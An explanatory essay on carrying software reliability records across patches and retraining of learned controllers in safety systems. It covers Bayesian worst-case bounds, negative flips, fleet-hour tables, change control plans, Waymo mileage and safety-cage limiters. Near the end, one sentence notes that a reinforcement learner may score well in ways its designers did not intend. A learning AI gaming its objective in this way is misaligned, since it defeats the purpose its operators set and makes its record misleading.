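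For some patches, an impact analysis can show whether the new version inherits the record. Suppose a trip program had handled 3,000 clean demands, supporting a failure probability below 10⁻³, before a bench test revealed that it ignores a high pressure when one transmitter is running its self-test while the other two disagree. A programmer then corrects a few lines that run only in that situation, which occurs in one demand in 2,000. If the analysis shows that the change cannot affect anything else, the new version behaves like the old one on the other 1,999 demands. Even a patch that always failed would add at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, so the bound rises to 1.5 × 10⁻³. After 300 clean tests of the corrected situation, it returns to almost exactly 10⁻³, although the assessor can be only 90% sure that the bounds from the old record and the new tests both hold. Resetting the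 count to zero would discard nearly all of this evidence.

The argument depends on nothing else having changed. A patch can alter the program's timing or where it stores data, and a new compiler can alter every instruction. An analyst without the source code can hardly rule out such changes.

### Patches that cannot wait

A supplier can save minor corrections for a yearly release, but not a patch for a security hole that attackers already know about. A clean record is no reason to delay such a patch. The formula for the probability of failure on demand weights each dangerous combination of inputs by how often the plant happens to produce it. An attacker can produce that combination deliberately, so a fault that chance would trigger once in 10,000 years can cause a failure on the day someone discovers it.

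The owner of a networked controller may therefore have to choose between a version with a long record and a known vulnerability, and a patched version with no record. The fleet of 2,000 controllers needs about two months to accumulate 3 million operating hours. If security patches arrive monthly and each one resets the count, the fleet never reaches even the more lenient figure for SIL 2.

Good design can reduce the conflict. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, developers should consider update procedures from the earliest stages of system design. If the networking code runs on its own processor and passes only a few checked values to the safety function, most security patches leave the safety code untouched, and the assessor has to re-examine only the separation. This separation does not help with vulnerabilities in the safety code itself.

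### When the assessor believes the new version is better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine how far an old system's record counts as evidence for its replacement when the required function and the environment stay the same. Regulators already use informal versions of this argument. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

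Write *p*ₐ for the old version's probability of failure on demand and *p*ᵦ for the new version's. The assessor states a confidence *c* that *p*ᵦ is no greater than *p*ₐ, and nothing else about the new version. Littlewood and colleagues then use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case. If the assessor knows *p*ₐ exactly, the worst case is that an improved version is only as good as the old one, and that a version which is not improved fails every time. The expected failure probability is then

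*c* × *p*ₐ + (1 − *c*).

With *p*ₐ = 10⁻³ and 90% confidence, this is about 0.10, a hundred times worse than the old version. Even 99% confidence gives 0.011, just above the SIL 2 band. So before the new version has handled any demands, doubt about the change outweighs the evidence from the old record.

A short run of the new version restores most of the confidence lost by changing versions. In the table, the assessor is 99% confident that the old version's failure probability was at most 10⁻³. The other columns give the new version's worst-case expected failure probability, calculated from Littlewood and colleagues' formulas. This expected value is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, so it can't be compared directly with a 95% bound.

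| Clean demands on the new version | 50% confident it is no worse | 90% confident | 90% confident, and a 50% chance that the old version had no dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

The first ten demands help so much because a version that fails most of the time would not get through them without a failure. After that, the middle columns level off at 10⁻³. The assessor has said only that the old version was probably no worse than this, so in the worst case both versions are exactly at that limit, and more demands without a failure cannot rule that out. The last column keeps falling because the assessor also allows that the old version may have been fault-free, in which case the new one probably is too.

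Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to use an assessor's detailed beliefs about the old version as the starting beliefs about the new one, even if the new version is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old version has an average failure probability of about 10⁻³. After the new version handles 100,000 demands without a failure, this approach gives it an average failure probability of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, while the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high. An improvement can make a bad program harder to detect. A version that failed once in 1,000 demands would almost never survive 100,000, but if the change reduced its failures to one in 30,000, it would have about a 4% chance of passing the same test.

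### What that belief rests on

Littlewood and colleagues knew of nobody who had given *c* a numerical value in a real assessment. For a bug fix, they suggest that 50% is a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Salako and colleagues would base the figure on how often fixes to similar systems, under similar approval procedures, had reduced reliability. A company with good patch records could calculate that frequency.

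Better development methods are weaker evidence than they seem that a new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Better methods produce better systems on average, but the old version may have been unusually good for its process, or the new one unusually poor for its own. A more reliable component can also make the whole system less reliable if its specification misstates what the system needs.

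The case for inheriting the record is strongest when the new version is the old one plus an independent monitor that can shut the plant down. The new system then fails dangerously only on demands where the old one also did, so it cannot be more likely to fail dangerously, whatever the old failure probability was. Some doubt remains because adding a monitor can introduce a design fault.

### Why retraining reaches further than a patch

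None of this evidence transfers easily to a learned controller. Training chooses the parameters **w** that minimise the total error over all the examples,

sum of error(*f*(*xᵢ*; **w**), *yᵢ*) over all *i*,

where *yᵢ* is the desired output for the readings *xᵢ*. Every example influences the same parameters, and the parameters influence every output.

Retraining on one new example can change a controller's other outputs, as a straight-line model shows. Suppose a controller fits a line to three examples in which readings of 10, 20 and 30 call for valve openings of 10%, 20% and 30%. Engineers then add an upset in which a reading of 40 called for 60%. The best-fitting line now gives 6%, 22% and 38% for the first three readings, all of which the old version had exactly right, and it still misses the new example by six percentage points. A neural network is more flexible than a line, so one extra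 example may hardly move distant outputs. But nobody can say which outputs are sure to stay the same, and two training runs on identical data can produce different models because training usually starts from random values.

According to TR 5469, if engineers add training data to deal with one risk, the data can also affect how the model deals with the others. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that an impact analysis of retraining cannot be fine-grained, so engineers must revalidate the whole learned system every time. The argument that preserved the trip program's record therefore cannot be used here, because it relied on an analysis that guaranteed identical behaviour on 1,999 demands in 2,000.

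### Cases that the old model got right

A negative flip is a case that the old model answered correctly and the new one does not. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The old models had solved between 121 and 296 tasks on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and the new models failed between 17 and 40 of those. On HumanEval, another set, the new models failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks that the old models had solved. Each update therefore lost at least 5.7% of the previously solved tasks on MBPP and at least 8% on HumanEval. In one case, the old model correctly gave the number of collisions between two opposing streams of *n* cars as *n*², and its successor answered *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

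These models are not controllers, and the updates were new public releases rather than routine retraining, so the percentages do not carry over to a chemical plant. An assessor should be more worried that the lost cases were not simply the ones the old model had found hard, and that none of the warning signals Sheng and Lu tested was best for every task and update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that image classifiers can also lose cases that the old model classified correctly with high confidence. An engineer therefore cannot test only the doubtful cases after retraining and assume that the rest are safe.

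The new version's failure probability is at most the old version's plus the share of demands that flip from success to failure. If the claimed limit is a failure probability of 10⁻³, a flip share of 5.7% would be 57 times that limit. Replaying 3,000 demands without a flip would show, at 95% confidence, that the share is below one in 1,000.

A trip function's record may be easy to rebuild for a new model, because the readings that call for a trip come before the trip's response. An engineer could run 3,000 logged demands through the new model in minutes and recover most of the record, provided the log contains the complete inputs and the engineers did not train the model on them. Engineers usually retrain on plant logs, so they would have to set some aside for this test. The method does not work for a column controller, since a new model would have moved the valves differently and the column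 would have reached different states.

### Starting the count again every month

If no hours carry over, a version has to earn its whole record before the next one replaces it. A month has 730 hours, and supporting 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour at 95% confidence takes 3 million failure-free hours. With monthly retraining, the supplier therefore needs

3,000,000 / 730 ≈ 4,100 units

running continuously. The table gives the numbers for other intervals, to two significant figures.

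| Time between releases | Units to support 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,800 | 18,000 | 180,000 |
| One month | 410 | 4,100 | 41,000 |
| Three months | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| One year | 34 | 340 | 3,400 |
| Five years | 7 | 68 | 680 |

Even these numbers are too low in practice, because each version would support the claim only on its last day in service. To make the claim for half of each month, a supplier would need 8,200 units. Over ten years of monthly releases, the fleet of 2,000 controllers would run for 175 million hours, but no single version would run for more than 1.46 million, which is enough for a bound of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ and a claim of SIL 1.

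### Releasing rarely

The simplest remedy is to freeze each version for longer. With one release a year, the same fleet reaches 3 million hours after 62 days, and the record then supports SIL 2, at the upper limit of its band, for the remaining ten months. Meanwhile, the next version can run alongside, reading the same instruments without moving any valves, much as operators at Yokkaichi reviewed the model's recommendations for six months. Such a trial can expose strange outputs before release, but it does not add hours of actual control.

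A frozen version cannot adapt to drift, which retraining can often correct. TR 5469 gives the examples of a change of season and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. Such changes need not coincide with a release date, so a fixed calendar is a poor basis for releases. It makes more sense to keep a version until monitoring shows that the plant has changed, though a plant that changes every month cannot have a proven-in-use controller of this kind.

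### Approving changes in advance

Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some future changes to a medical device when it approves the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. Changes within an approved plan do not need a new application.

A similar plan for a column controller might allow retraining on a new season's data but not an extra sensor or a larger network. It could require each version to handle a set of simulated upsets, and it could specify when operators would return to the previous version. TR 5469 names two practical problems that such a plan would have to solve: how to tell when an update is safe to carry out and how to detect a failed update.

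A plan of this kind permits updates but adds no operating hours to the record. The approval is only as good as the acceptance test, which becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the test has a 5% chance of passing a version just above the permitted failure probability, and all twelve versions in a year are that bad, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. Developers who see the results will also tend to choose models that suit the test, so it needs new cases each time. Within those limits, the plan is useful to a Route 2S applicant mainly because it produces a documented history of updates, from which an assessor could estimate how often retraining makes the controller worse.

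### Waymo's miles across versions

Another approach is to credit an organisation for repeatedly producing acceptable versions. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems to support a claim that a new one is free of faults. Nuclear assessors have used a related model, which treats the failure rates of similar systems as draws from one unknown distribution and estimates that distribution from all their records. Littlewood and colleagues object that an assessor must then describe beliefs about how the systems are related, and that the similarity is hard to demonstrate for software.

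The largest record of this type belongs to Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis. Waymo (2026) reported in September that its cars had driven about 270 million miles, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers. An earlier Waymo update stressed that the company's safety performance "remained robust" after it added airports and a new city. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles.

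This is strong evidence that the service as a whole has been safer than human drivers in its cities, but much weaker evidence about the next version. If 27 successive versions had each driven 10 million miles, and the last crashed twice as often as the others, it would raise the average crash rate over all 270 million miles by less than 4%. An average can also hide large differences between places. In the IIHS analysis, the reduction in crashes of all kinds was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco.

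The software safety researcher Philip Koopman makes the same objection about deaths. When Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, he estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average American driver, and only if updates never created a new defect. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had reached 220.6 million miles, having added about 50 million in less than six months. At that pace, driving RAND's 275 million miles would take under three years. This growth has largely solved the problem of time, but updates remain a problem because the miles count in full only if one version, or versions with no differences that matter, drove all of them.

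Waymo's researchers do not treat past mileage as proof of how a new release will perform. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (2023) explains that when the company considers an update, it can only predict the update's performance, and that crash data from the road can later confirm those predictions. A long series of confirmed predictions is a good reason to trust the review that precedes each release. If all 27 versions in the example had proved acceptable, the rule for a developer's past products would give the next one a 28 in 29 chance of being acceptable. An assessor could use that as a prior, but the remaining 3% doubt is far too large for a SIL claim until the new version has driven many miles itself.

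### A fixed limiter around the learned part

A designer can also arrange the system so that the part with the operating record never changes. A conventional program, sometimes called a safety cage, checks each output of the learned controller and overrides any that would take the plant outside a safe region. Engineers can retrain the controller while the safety cage keeps the same code and continues to accumulate operating hours. As with an added monitor, whatever the controller has learned, the system then fails dangerously only if both the controller and the safety cage fail.

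Simple limits on the output are often not enough, because a plant takes time to respond. If the level in a column can rise by five percentage points a minute and closing the valve takes two minutes to have an effect, a limiter that must keep the level below 80% has to act at 70%. TR 5469 refers to methods from control theory, such as barrier functions, for calculating these margins. The resulting limits tend to be conservative. If they are too tight, the learned controller merely reproduces the limiter's behaviour, and its owner gains nothing.

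Retraining can still weaken the limiter's record by changing how often, and in what conditions, the limiter has to act. Suppose the learned controller drives the column towards flooding once a year, and the limiter fails on one such demand in 1,000. The column then floods from this cause once in 1,000 years. If a retrained model drives the column towards flooding every month, the interval falls to 83 years, although the limiter is unchanged. The new model may also push the column into states in which the limiter has never operated. The correction for a changed operational profile therefore applies after every retraining, and the owner should count the limiter's interventions separately for each version.

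Using a limiter is still the most convincing of the available approaches for process plants. A limiter with a few inputs is small enough to test thoroughly, and a company that writes a new one can follow the standard from the start instead of relying on operating history. The approach works less well where the safe region is hard to define. For example, a limiter that keeps a car away from pedestrians has to recognise them, which usually takes another learned model.

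### Controllers that keep learning

A controller that learns continually and updates its parameters once a minute is a new program every minute, so no version lasts even the month that monthly retraining allows. If only the hours of identical copies count, supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would take 18 million copies that all receive the same updates. Copies that learn separately soon differ from one another, so the supplier cannot add up their hours.

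An applicant could instead treat the controller and its learning rule as one fixed program, with the parameters as part of its memory. Schäbe and Braband's model permits this in principle, because it lets each output depend on all earlier inputs. But their theorem also requires stationary triggers, and a controller that keeps accumulating experience never reaches a steady state. A controller whose parameters depended only on the last 30 days of data would come closer to meeting this requirement. Its operating hours might then count as evidence for a new plant whose data resembled those in the record.

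Learning in service also creates hazards that a frozen model does not have. A reinforcement learner improves by trying actions with unknown results, which TR 5469 identifies as a particular danger when the program is connected to a hazardous process. It may also score well in ways its designers did not intend. A clean record from a period of little exploration would be a poor guide to what happens when the learner next tries something new.

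The standards leave little room for controllers that keep learning in operation. Morikawa and Matsubara read the 2010 edition as forbidding or strongly discouraging repeated learning in safety software, since it amounts to reconfiguring the program while it runs. TR 5469's example scheme permits it only for software isolated from the safety function. A fixed limiter does not provide that isolation, because the controller can still change how often the limiter has to act. To use new data, an owner can train a copy of the model offline, test it and release it as a new frozen version.
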